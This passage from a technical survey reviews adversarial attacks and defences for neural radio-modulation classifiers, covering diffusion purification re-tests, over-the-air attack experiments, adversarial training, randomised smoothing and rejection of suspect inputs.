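The weight $\mu$ is an obvious target for an informed attacker. When the detector detects little sign of an attack, $\mu$ is low and the answer comes almost entirely from the ordinary classifier, which receives the unfiltered recording. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation that fools this classifier while keeping $\mu$ low, much like the joint attack that defeated the autoencoder detector. The detector depends on high frequencies, and Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that confines perturbations to a narrow band so that filters can't remove them, but they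 didn't test their defence against that attack.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation*, apply a diffusion model to neural receivers. They use the model's denoising gradients to move the received input towards more likely data, and combine several of the receiver's predictions. Across a range of attacks, this reduced the bit-error rate by a factor of about ten relative to other defences. The reduction in bit-error rate can't be converted into classification accuracy, because a receiver must recover the individual symbols, while a classifier needs only enough of the waveform to recognise the modulation.

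### DiffPure and its first re-test

Image research gives a better idea of what happens when attackers target these denoisers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known image denoiser of this kind, DiffPure, which uses a pre-trained diffusion model. Unlike Liu and colleagues' denoiser, DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the input to drown out the adversarial perturbation. It then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each.

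Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise accumulates. The theorem applies to whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that an individual image keeps its class. Too much noise also destroys the information the classifier needs, so choosing the noise level in DiffPure involves the same compromise as choosing the start time.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had an accuracy of 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255 in the attack. The best classifier of the same size that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24% under attack. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, with changes of up to 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93%, three points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design.

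These were meant to be adaptive attacks, with gradients computed through the whole filter. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

One of their own experiments gave a hint that the attack might be too weak. When they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness protects the classifier, but it could equally have been making the attacker's gradients less useful.

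Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened version of the filter instead of using the adjoint method. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and with few enough steps ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They ran 200 PGD steps against DiffPure, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. This reduced accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients.

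The new figure is well below the 65.24% achieved by the adversarially trained classifier that DiffPure had supposedly beaten. Other purification methods lost even more. GDMP, another diffusion filter, dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, dropped from 47.18% to zero.

DiffPure did much better when the attack limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to 0.5 instead of limiting the change in each pixel, with accuracy of 79.45% under PGD and 81.70% under AutoAttack. Unlike *MagNet*, DiffPure therefore kept substantial accuracy against an attacker who could compute gradients through it, though its accuracy depended on the type of perturbation.

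### Later tests and replies

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles that had made earlier attacks on diffusion filters ineffective: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use, and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) reduced memory use by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which made it possible to compute the full gradient of the original filter. Its attack used 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws, as Lee and Kim's did. Liu and Wei report that DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy under this attack, so the shortened filter had been a good approximation. They also cite a test in which controlling the randomness reduced accuracy to 16.8%.

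Liu and Wei also question the usual explanation of why diffusion filters work, which is that they move inputs back towards the clean original. For attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average distance to the clean original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. Even a deterministic version increased the distance to 2.81. They attribute the lasting protection to the shrinking of small changes described earlier, which can happen even when the output is further from the original. Wang and colleagues, who compared many image filters, likewise found that purification more often smooths or redirects perturbations than reverses them. Liu and colleagues justify their radio denoiser by saying that it brings signals closer to the clean ones, but that may not be what makes such a filter robust.

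Testing a diffusion filter properly still takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real*, researchers first trained a substitute network to imitate the filter, but attacks computed through the substitute were ineffective. They then ran 100 PGD steps on the filter itself, which took two days on two data-centre GPUs. Accuracy varied from step to step because of the filter's randomness, averaging 28.1% over the second half of the run, with a low of 21.9%.

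Some recent papers still use much shorter attacks. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise at the frequencies where images have little power, because perturbations tend to concentrate there. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.02% under PGD and 94.14% on clean images. But the attack used only ten steps and ten random draws, and it lowered DiffPure's reported accuracy by less than a point, to 85.55%.

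The table collects the published results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Test | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, shortened filter | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, shortened filter | 46.84% |
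| *ADBM* | PGD, 200 steps, full gradients | 45.83% |
| Later test cited by Liu and Wei | Randomness controlled | 16.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | PGD, ten steps, different classifier | 85.55% |

Huang and colleagues used a larger classifier, CLIP, which could explain some of the gap. But CLIP isn't robust by itself, since without a filter PGD cut its accuracy to 2.15%. The test barely affects DiffPure, so it provides little evidence about whether *MANI-Pure* is better.

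In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add much more noise than gentle filtering does, both before and during denoising. To stop an image drifting into another class, they correct it at intervals so that it ends up neither too close to the original nor too far from it. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, about two points above the previous best. The filter needs only 29 steps, few enough for an attacker to compute full gradients, and they say the defence doesn't rely on obscuring those gradients.

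That figure is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack was weaker against randomised filters than PGD with averaging. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that more noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, and such protection can shrink when the attacker averages over more draws.

Speed matters more for radio than for most image tasks. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on a data-centre GPU, compared with 47 seconds for the most accurate earlier version. Denoising a recording of 1,024 I/Q samples should be faster, because it contains about a hundredth as many numbers as such a picture. But a receiver taking a million samples a second collects a new recording every millisecond.

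## Experiments on what the radio channel does to an attack

In most of the radio tests so far, researchers added the perturbation to stored recordings in software. An attacker who has to transmit it loses much of the control over what reaches the classifier. Kim and colleagues write the received signal as

$$r = H_t x + H_a\delta + n,$$

where $x$ is the transmitter's signal, $\delta$ the attacker's perturbation and $n$ the noise. $H_t$ and $H_a$ are diagonal matrices that describe the two paths to the receiver. Each entry is a complex number that scales one sample and rotates its phase.

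A transmitter that perturbs its own signal avoids most of the difficulty, because the signal and perturbation take the same path. The receiver gets $H_t(x+\delta)+n$, in which the signal and perturbation keep their relative strength, phase and timing. A separate attacker lacks this advantage. It also doesn't know what the transmitter will send next, so it usually has to rely on universal perturbations. These arrive with an unpredictable delay and phase because the two radios don't share a clock.

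In the linear analysis, if a perturbation points along the classifier's gradient but arrives rotated by an angle $\theta$, its effect on the score gap is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. The effect is halved at 60 degrees and disappears at 90 degrees, and beyond that the perturbation helps the true class. A real classifier isn't linear and has several wrong classes, so a rotated perturbation may still cause an error, but the attacker can't rely on it. As with random filters, attackers usually compute the perturbation over many random delays and rotations and keep what works for most of them.

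### Attacks designed for a particular channel

Kim and colleagues simulated a separate attacker against VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. Their channel combined signal loss over distance, random obstruction and Rayleigh fading, the random variation in signal strength caused by overlapping reflections. They assumed the perturbation arrived synchronised with the signal.

An attacker who knows the channel can include it in the gradient, just as with a filter. If $g$ is the gradient at the classifier's input, the best signal to transmit is proportional to $H_a^{*}g$, where the star denotes the complex conjugate. This cancels each rotation and puts the most power into the samples that the channel carries best. Dividing by the channel, a more obvious method, gives the receiver exactly the perturbation computed without a channel, but puts most of the power into the samples that the channel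 weakens most. If the classifier is equally sensitive to two samples, and the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth, the conjugate method shifts the score gap by 1.00 and division by only 0.20 for the same transmitted power.

The paper gives the accuracies only as curves, but the text describes how the attacks compare.

| What the attacker knows | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
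| Classifier and signal; ignores the channel | Close to no attack when the perturbation is weak |
| Classifier, signal and exact channel | The largest loss, using the conjugate method |
| Classifier and exact channel, but not the signal | A larger loss than when the attacker knows the channel only statistically |
| Classifier, signal and the channel's statistics | A much smaller loss than with the exact channel |
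| A substitute classifier of the same design | About the same as with the channel's statistics |
| A substitute classifier of a different design | About the same as ignoring the channel, when the perturbation is strong |

Kim and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the channel's statistics. They drew many random channels, computed a perturbation for each and used the first principal component of those perturbations. When the attacker did not know the upcoming signal, their best method used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution. They trained it on perturbations, averaged the codes of 40 perturbations and decoded the average into a single one. In this simulation, knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal.

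A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. The attacker could fool both with one transmission by adding the gradients for the two paths, but this required knowing both channels.

The simulation probably exaggerates how much an attack weakens when the attacker ignores the channel. If the channel scaled and rotated all 128 samples equally, dividing the perturbation by the channel would produce the same signal as multiplying it by the channel's conjugate, once the attacker had adjusted the power. The methods performed differently, so the channel must have varied within each recording. But at a million samples a second, 128 samples last 0.13 milliseconds, and a channel between slow-moving radios hardly changes in that time. An attacker who ignored such a channel would get only the perturbation's overall rotation and strength wrong, unless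 echoes also distorted it.

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, trained a generator network to create perturbations using channel distribution information (CDI), which describes the channel's statistics but not its current state. The generator's output passes through a random simulated channel. One discriminator then compares the result with Gaussian noise, and another compares it with perturbations computed as if there were no channel. The generator learns to produce signals that resemble both when they reach the receiver. For the same loss of accuracy, the attack needed about half as much perturbation power at the receiver (3 dB less) as Kim and colleagues' statistical method. The attacker still had access to the classifier and its training data.

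### Many perturbations against subtraction

Bahramali and colleagues built their generator $G$ so that a receiver can't learn one fixed perturbation and subtract it. It turns a random number $z$ into a new universal perturbation each time. In compact form, with $\theta$ as the unknown phase and $f$ as the classifier, training looks for

$$\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\sum_y L\big(f(y+e^{i\theta}G(z)),\,f(y)\big),$$

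where $y$ runs over the attacker's own training signals and each $G(z)$ has to stay within a power limit. Without a defence, the generator did no better against a modulation classifier than a single fixed perturbation.

The defence they tested relies on pilots, which are signals the receiver knows in advance. The receiver subtracts the pilot from each received signal, leaving the perturbation plus noise, and averages the result over 10,000 pilots. If the perturbation is always the same, averaging reduces the noise power by 40 dB and gives an almost perfect estimate of the perturbation. Subtracting this estimate from later signals nearly cancels the attack, which is why the single perturbation did almost no harm. The perturbation's phase must also stay constant during the measurement, because randomly rotated copies would cancel out in the average.

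When the perturbations vary, the receiver can estimate only their mean $m$. Subtracting it leaves $\delta-m$ and lowers the average power by the power of $m$. If the perturbations point in unrelated directions, $m$ is close to zero and subtraction removes almost nothing. In a test on a communication system, the first version of the generator produced outputs so alike that subtracting their mean cancelled much of the attack. Bahramali and colleagues then trained the generator to make successive outputs differ, and the defence stopped working.

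The defence itself may partly explain why accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.23 when the generator was tested against subtraction. The defender trained a second generator of the same design and subtracted one of its outputs. If that output is unrelated to the attacker's and equally strong, subtracting it doubles the perturbation's power on average. Bahramali and colleagues report that this defender made matters worse, but that a defender with the generator's exact parameters could cancel the attack. That defender would presumably also need the random number $z$, unless the generator's outputs were very similar.

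The autoencoders in the study are communication systems rather than defensive filters. The result does not carry over to filters, because a filter rebuilds the signal from the recording without needing to know which perturbation the attacker chose. A filter that removes one perturbation from outside the signal surface may also remove others. But an attacker with a copy of the filter could replace $f(\cdot)$ in the formula with $C(F(\cdot))$, and the generator would then learn perturbations that survive filtering.

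Many receivers that classify modulation also can't subtract the perturbation. A jammer or spectrum monitor receives an unknown signal, so it has no pilots with which to measure the perturbation.

### Measurements with real radios

*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning: Detection of the Attack and its Physical Robustness* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) tests two ways of detecting FGSM on stored recordings from RML2018.01A. Despite its subtitle, it contains no over-the-air measurements. The first test compares a signal's ratio of peak to average power with the values typical of clean signals. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller argue that this test should still work after transmission because a channel affects high and low amplitudes alike. That holds for a channel that only scales and rotates the signal, but echoes can change the peaks. The other test uses the classifier's output probabilities,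 and they acknowledge that the channel alone may shift its results.

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) transmitted their attacks between software radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart. The target was a classifier for the 24 modulation types in the RML2018.01A dataset. In the main test, one radio sent the signal and the perturbation together, so both took the same path. Lu, Xu and colleagues' transmitter, which hid its fingerprint on an LTE network, also had this advantage.

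Moving from simulation to transmission over 4 feet lowered accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and by 3.7% on attacked ones, so the attack remained effective. Sandler and colleagues think accuracy fell because they had trained the classifier only on simulated data. Over the rest of the range, accuracy changed by less than 1% even though the signal weakened by 11.8 dB.

In the next experiment, a universal perturbation sent from a second radio with random delays lost only a moderate part of its effect. Computing the perturbation over random phases was crucial to this result. However, a cable synchronised the radios' clocks, which removed clock mismatch, one of the main problems for an attacker using a separate radio. At 5 GHz, two clocks that differ by one part in a million produce frequencies 5 kHz apart. At ten million samples a second, the perturbation then rotates by about half a turn relative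 to the signal over a 1,024-sample recording.

Noise also weakens the attacks that a separate transmitter can use. In simulation, when Sandler and colleagues added enough Gaussian noise after a universal perturbation, the perturbation did no more harm than the noise. But a PGD perturbation made for the individual recording still worked when the noise was equally strong.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that did not use synchronised clocks. It attacked five networks that detect drones' radio signals in spectrograms. The attackers transmitted a short universal waveform in a loop, about 10 dB below the drone's signal. They aimed to hide one drone model, the Mavic 2 Zoom, while the detectors still found three others. They didn't have the target networks, so they trained the waveform on substitutes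 of the same five designs. The table gives the range of results across the five detectors.

| Distance from the receiver | Target signals missed, no attack | Target signals missed, attack | Other drones' signals missed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 3.3–18.3% |

These rates count a signal as missed if no detection reaches a confidence of 0.4. In software tests, the same waveform reduced average precision, which covers all confidence levels, from at least 0.90 to between 0.23 and 0.54. Some of the missed drones may therefore have produced detections below this threshold, which an operator could recover by lowering it, though this would also cause more false alarms. Gazit and colleagues also adjusted the transmitter so that the waveform arrived at the strength used in software. Their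 result shows that the waveform survives a real channel, but not how far away an attacker could be.

An attack on a spectrogram is also less sensitive to phase than an attack on I/Q samples. Each column of the spectrogram covers about 8 microseconds and records only magnitudes, so a small frequency error makes little difference within a column. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an unsynchronised attacker would do as well against a modulation classifier that reads I/Q samples directly.

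Not knowing the signal seems to hinder an attacker less than the channel does. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded ten commercial LoRa transmitters, a type of low-power radio for connected devices. They computed a universal perturbation using other devices and a different neural network, and it made the classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets. But they added the perturbation in software after the receiver had processed the signal, so this wasn't an over-the-air attack.

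### An over-the-air attack on a defended classifier

In *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Li, Lin and colleagues transmitted attacks at a transformer-based modulation classifier defended by adversarial training, without an autoencoder. They recorded 21 signal types indoors and outdoors, used the defended network to compute a perturbation for each type, and sent the perturbations from a separate radio.

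| Location | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attack in software | Defended, attack in software | Defended, attack over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, clear path | 92.57% | 5.31% | 67.51% | 20.97% |
| Indoors, clear path | 81.67% | 6.94% | 71.20% | 49.37% |
| Indoors, blocked path | 83.59% | 6.13% | 67.87% | 50.59% |

The attack appeared much stronger over the air, but that test also used newly recorded signals, and new conditions alone can greatly reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested their classifier on clean signals at familiar locations but with a new distance and power, accuracy averaged 64.93%. In unfamiliar locations, it averaged 57.59% or 55.29%, depending on whether distance and power also changed, and individual results ranged from 21.63% to 72.51%.

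New recording conditions could therefore account for the entire indoor drop of 17 to 22 points. The outdoor drop of 47 points is harder to explain that way, although Li and colleagues attribute it to changes in the weather and surroundings. They didn't report the defended classifier's accuracy on clean signals from the same session, which would have separated the effect of the new conditions from that of the attack. The channel may even have weakened the perturbation, while the new conditions lowered accuracy enough to hide this.

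### What the channel means for a filter

The channel could make a filter look better than it is. An attack that arrives weak or rotated does less harm to any receiver, so high accuracy over the air is weak evidence for the filter without the same measurement on an unfiltered classifier. If an attacker ignores both the channel and the filter, the factors by which they reduce the attack's effect multiply. In the earlier projection example, the filter left 1% of an oblivious attack's effect, and a phase error of 60 degrees would halve that to 0.5%. An attacker who knows both the channel and the filter can account for them by transmitting $H_a^{*}A^\top w$.

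The real-radio tests give little reason to rely on the channel for protection at short range. The attacks by Sandler and colleagues and by Gazit and colleagues remained effective without exact knowledge of the channel because the researchers had prepared them for random phases or delays. The attacks that weakened severely in Kim and colleagues' simulation had no such preparation. Distance could still limit a real attacker, but none of these experiments tested a separate attacker with a fixed power budget at long range.

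There is better evidence that the channel disturbs clean signals, and a filter would receive those disturbed signals. A filter trained on varied channels might remove some of the distortion and help the classifier, but one trained without echoes may distort the signal further. A detector based on reconstruction error would probably raise more false alarms after a move to a new location.

Flawed training data adds to this problem. Li and colleagues found that many of the AM-DSB and WBFM recordings in RML2016.10a contain only noise or a flat line, even at nominal SNRs of 4 to 18 dB. The dataset's creators attribute this to silences in the audio. An autoencoder trained on these recordings learns to treat noise as a clean signal.

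None of these studies tested an autoencoder filter over the air, though others may have. Such a test would need little more equipment than Sandler and colleagues had. Researchers could transmit each signal with and without a perturbation in the same session, record the received signals, and run the same recordings through the classifier with and without the filter. Half of the perturbations should come from an attack on the classifier alone and half from an attack on the filter and classifier together.

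## Alternatives tested against informed attackers

Most radio tests of autoencoder filters used attacks that did not account for the filter. Researchers have often tested other defences more strictly, especially adversarial training and the rejection of suspect inputs. Randomised smoothing goes further and guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

### Adversarial training

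In adversarial training, the classifier learns from attacks on itself. With $L$ as the loss, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which a few PGD steps approximate using the network's current parameters. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked recordings. The two alternate throughout training, so the attacks are updated as the network changes. A version that needs less compute generates the perturbations once, on the original network, and adds them to the training data, but a network trained this way learns to resist only attacks on the original network.

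As with autoencoder pre-training, an attacker who has the trained network's parameters knows the whole defence, so running PGD on the network is a fully informed attack.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard ran an early full test on modulation classifiers in *SafeAMC* (2022). They used all 24 modulation types in RML2018.01A at every SNR from −20 to 30 dB. They trained with seven-step PGD attacks and tested with 20-step attacks computed on the defended network.

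| Network | PSR of training attacks | Accuracy, no attack | Attack at −25 dB | Attack at −20 dB | Attack at −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | No adversarial training | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 | −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 | −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Residual network | No adversarial training | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Residual network | −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
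| Residual network | −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

All these accuracies are low partly because many of the recordings are mostly noise. Training against −20 dB attacks lowered the residual network's accuracy on clean signals by 24.7 points and raised its accuracy under an attack of the same strength by 14.8 points. If every attack had that strength, the training would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 63% of recordings were attacked. For VT-CNN2, which had less clean accuracy to lose, the break-even share is about 29%. Training against stronger attacks lowered the residual network's accuracy in every column, so Maroto and colleagues recommend tuning the strength of the training attacks like any other setting.

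Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Maroto and colleagues observe that a perturbation at −20 dB can make a 16QAM signal truly closer to 64QAM, or the reverse. No classifier can then do better than guess between the two.

They also examined how the attacks moved individual symbols. A perturbation computed to make an ordinary network more confident of BPSK moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. On the adversarially trained network, the symbols moved towards the two points that BPSK uses. An attacker facing that network therefore has to make the signal look more like the target modulation, and an autoencoder filter would have trouble undoing that change too.

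Li and colleagues, whose over-the-air attack appeared earlier, matched the power of each training perturbation to the noise measured in the recordings. A transformer trained this way reached 71.20% accuracy on their indoor recordings under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 66.32% for the same transformer trained with the *SafeAMC* procedure. With VT-CNN2 in place of the transformer, accuracy was 62.18% with noise-matched training and 54.10% with *SafeAMC*. Switching from VT-CNN2 to the transformer therefore raised accuracy more than switching from *SafeAMC* to noise-matched training. Li and colleagues report the transformer's accuracy on clean signals only before adversarial training, so the effect of that training on clean accuracy is unknown. Adversarial training took about 5.5 times as much computation as ordinary training.

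### Attacks that the training did not include

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) says the main limitation of adversarial training is that it works poorly against unfamiliar attacks. For example, a network trained on FGSM often remains vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Adversarial training with FGSM can fail against a new attack for two reasons. FGSM may have found only some of the harmful perturbations within the size limit, in which case training with a better attack should help. Or the new attack may use perturbations that exceed the limit, which the training was not meant to cover. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed size limit, so a poor result against it could have either cause.

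Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, compared several defences on RML2016.10a. Adversarial training did relatively well when the test attack was the same type as the training attack. Randomised smoothing consistently did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which wasn't used in any of the adversarial training. But they set that attack's strength by the number of iterations, from 5 to 20, so the result can't be tied to a perturbation power.

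Their own defence estimates how much each of the 128 time positions helps or hurts the correct label, removes the most harmful positions and fine-tunes the classifier on attacked recordings. At the highest perturbation strength, it raised accuracy by about 25 points under FGSM, 51 under BIM and 34 under PGD. However, the attacks came before the fine-tuning, so they did not target the fine-tuned network. The receiver also needs labelled recordings altered by the same attack. An attacker who knew this could switch to a new attack after the fine-tuning.

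Owfi and colleagues propose meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, and they treat each attack type as a task. For each task $T$, the method takes a trial step from the current parameters, $\theta_T'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_T(\theta)$. It then updates $\theta$ to lower the losses measured after these trial steps. Once in service, the classifier also uses a few labelled pilot signals to adjust to a new channel. The method thus responds to both problems in Li and colleagues' experiment, unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar recording conditions. But the earlier version of the method was designed for black-box attacks, and an informed attacker could attack the adapted network.

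### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each I and Q value, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(z(p_A)-z(p_B)\big),$$

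where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below $R$ can change the winning label. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, take this result from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 work on images.

The guarantee holds because a perturbation of length $d$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winner's $z$ falls from $z(p_A)$ to $z(p_A)-d/s$ and the runner-up's rises from $z(p_B)$ to $z(p_B)+d/s$, and the two are equal when $d=R$. The argument does not depend on how the classifier or the attack works, so it covers an attacker who knows everything except the noise still to be drawn. A label that is guaranteed to be stable can still be wrong.

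For example, if $s=0.1$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, then $z(0.99)=2.326$, $z(0.01)=-2.326$ and $R=0.233$. A recording of 1,024 complex samples with unit average power has an energy of 1,024, and a perturbation of length 0.233 has an energy of 0.054. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations up to a PSR of about −43 dB.

That is very weak for a radio attack. The defender's noise has a power of $2\times0.1^2=0.02$ per sample, or −17 dB relative to the signal, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 26 dB weaker than that noise. To cover a PSR of −20 dB with the same probabilities, $s$ would have to be about 1.4. The classifier would then need to classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly with the added noise almost 6 dB stronger than the signal.

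### Smoothing on radio signals

Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. They first added noise only in training, using ten noisy copies of each recording. Weak noise ($s=0.001$ or $0.005$) raised accuracy at every perturbation strength they tested. Stronger noise helped against large perturbations but made the classifier more vulnerable to small ones. They attribute part of the improvement to the extra training data, since the network had more parameters than there were training recordings.

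In operation, the classifier labelled 20 noisy copies of each recording and accepted the most common label only if a statistical test at 95% confidence supported its lead. The paper describes two attacked 64QAM recordings. In one, 14 copies were classified as 64QAM and six as 16QAM, so the classifier abstained even though the majority was right. In the other, all 20 were classified as 64QAM, and the paper calls this result certified.

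The certified radius isn't reported, but it would be tiny. If all 20 votes agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, which gives $R\approx0.0011$ for $s=0.001$. For recordings with a total energy of 1, like those in RML2016.10b, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to a PSR of about −59 dB. A perturbation 10 dB below the receiver noise would be about 39 dB stronger than that limit.

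Zhang and colleagues combined smoothing with a low-pass filter because the signals in RML2016.10a are concentrated at low frequencies, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread more widely. They report that the defence raised VT-CNN2's accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. Training the classifier on filtered signals worked better than adding the filter only after training.

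The filter seems to explain little of this gain. On average, it weakened the signals by 1.94 dB and the perturbations by 2.47 dB, an advantage of about half a decibel. Without AM-SSB, a modulation that lost almost 10 dB, the advantage is only about 1.3 dB. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the attacks took the filter into account. If they didn't, part of the gain may come from designing the attacks against one network and testing them on another, and an informed attacker could keep the perturbation at low frequencies.

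Their comparison with adversarial training also gives smoothing an advantage, because the version of adversarial training they describe computes perturbations on the original classifier, which is less demanding than the *SafeAMC* procedure.

They show certified accuracy, the share of recordings that are both correctly labelled and certified to a given radius, only as curves. They write that plain smoothing consistently did best when discussing the curves, but rank the filtered version higher in their conclusion. The noise level is also unclear. They set it to 0.001, which they call the variance, and used 10,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. If 0.001 is actually the standard deviation, no radius can exceed about 0.0032, yet they mention radii of 0.01 and 0.02. If it is the variance, the largest possible radius is about 0.10. For recordings with a total energy of 1, this would be a PSR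 of −20 dB, which is a useful level but still a weaker perturbation than FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.01$, at about −16 dB.

### Putting a denoiser inside the vote

The certified-radius formula holds for any classifier, including one with a denoiser in front of it. A defender can therefore use denoised smoothing: add noise to each copy of the signal, pass it through the denoiser, classify the result and take the majority vote.

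The denoiser makes the votes agree more often. Suppose that with $s=0.1$, the right label gets 70% of the votes without a denoiser and 95% with one, and the runner-up gets the rest. The radius then rises from 0.052 to 0.164, which allows almost 10 dB more perturbation power. A poor denoiser would split the votes and shrink the radius, but it could not make the guarantee false. A denoiser used without the voting gives no indication of how small a perturbation would change the classifier's answer.

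Inside the vote, a denoising autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise also performs the task it was trained for, because most of what it has to remove is Gaussian noise of a known strength. The flow-matching denoiser would suit this well because the user can set it to match $s$.

If the filter comes before the noise instead of after it, Zhang and colleagues prove a radius of only $R/\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to its input. The earlier example filter, which adds its two inputs, has $\Lambda=\sqrt2$, so it shrinks the guaranteed radius by the same factor by which it helped the adaptive attacker. A low-pass filter that leaves the lowest frequencies at full strength has $\Lambda=1$ and doesn't enlarge the radius by itself.

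Zhang and colleagues tested both orders with a fixed low-pass filter. No published radio test seems to have used a trained denoiser in that position. The number of copies would make live use difficult. One transformer classifier needs 0.21 milliseconds per recording, so 10,000 copies would take about two seconds, far longer than the recording itself lasts, even without counting the denoiser.

### Rejecting suspect inputs

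Neural rejection flags recordings using the outputs of the classifier's last layer, whereas an autoencoder detector uses the recording itself. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024; journal version 2021) took the method from image research and applied it to VT-CNN2 in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*. They gave the last layer's outputs to a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that scores each class by how close the outputs are to stored training examples. If no class scores above a threshold, the receiver rejects the recording. They also trained the network with added noise and with labels set slightly below full certainty.

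The attacker had all the parameters and knew the threshold. An attack counted as successful only if the wrong class won with a score high enough to avoid rejection. The threshold rejected 10% of the clean recordings that the system would otherwise have labelled correctly. These are some of the accuracies at an SNR of 10 dB, with a rejection counted as a correct answer:

| Modulation | Undefended, PSR −20 dB | Defended, PSR −20 dB | Undefended, PSR −10 dB | Defended, PSR −10 dB |
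|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 64QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

The attack took only one gradient step, so a stronger attack would probably have done more damage. The scores also fall exponentially with distance from the stored examples, which can make the gradients too small to guide an attack.

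In the later study that defeated the autoencoder detector, Zhang and colleagues used PGD and again assumed the attacker knew the rejection rule. They combined rejection with a form of adversarial training that gives each recording its own perturbation limit and raises that limit only while the classifier still labels the perturbed recording correctly. This keeps recordings near a class boundary from distorting it. At a PSR of about −20 dB, the combination was about 12% more accurate than the earlier version.

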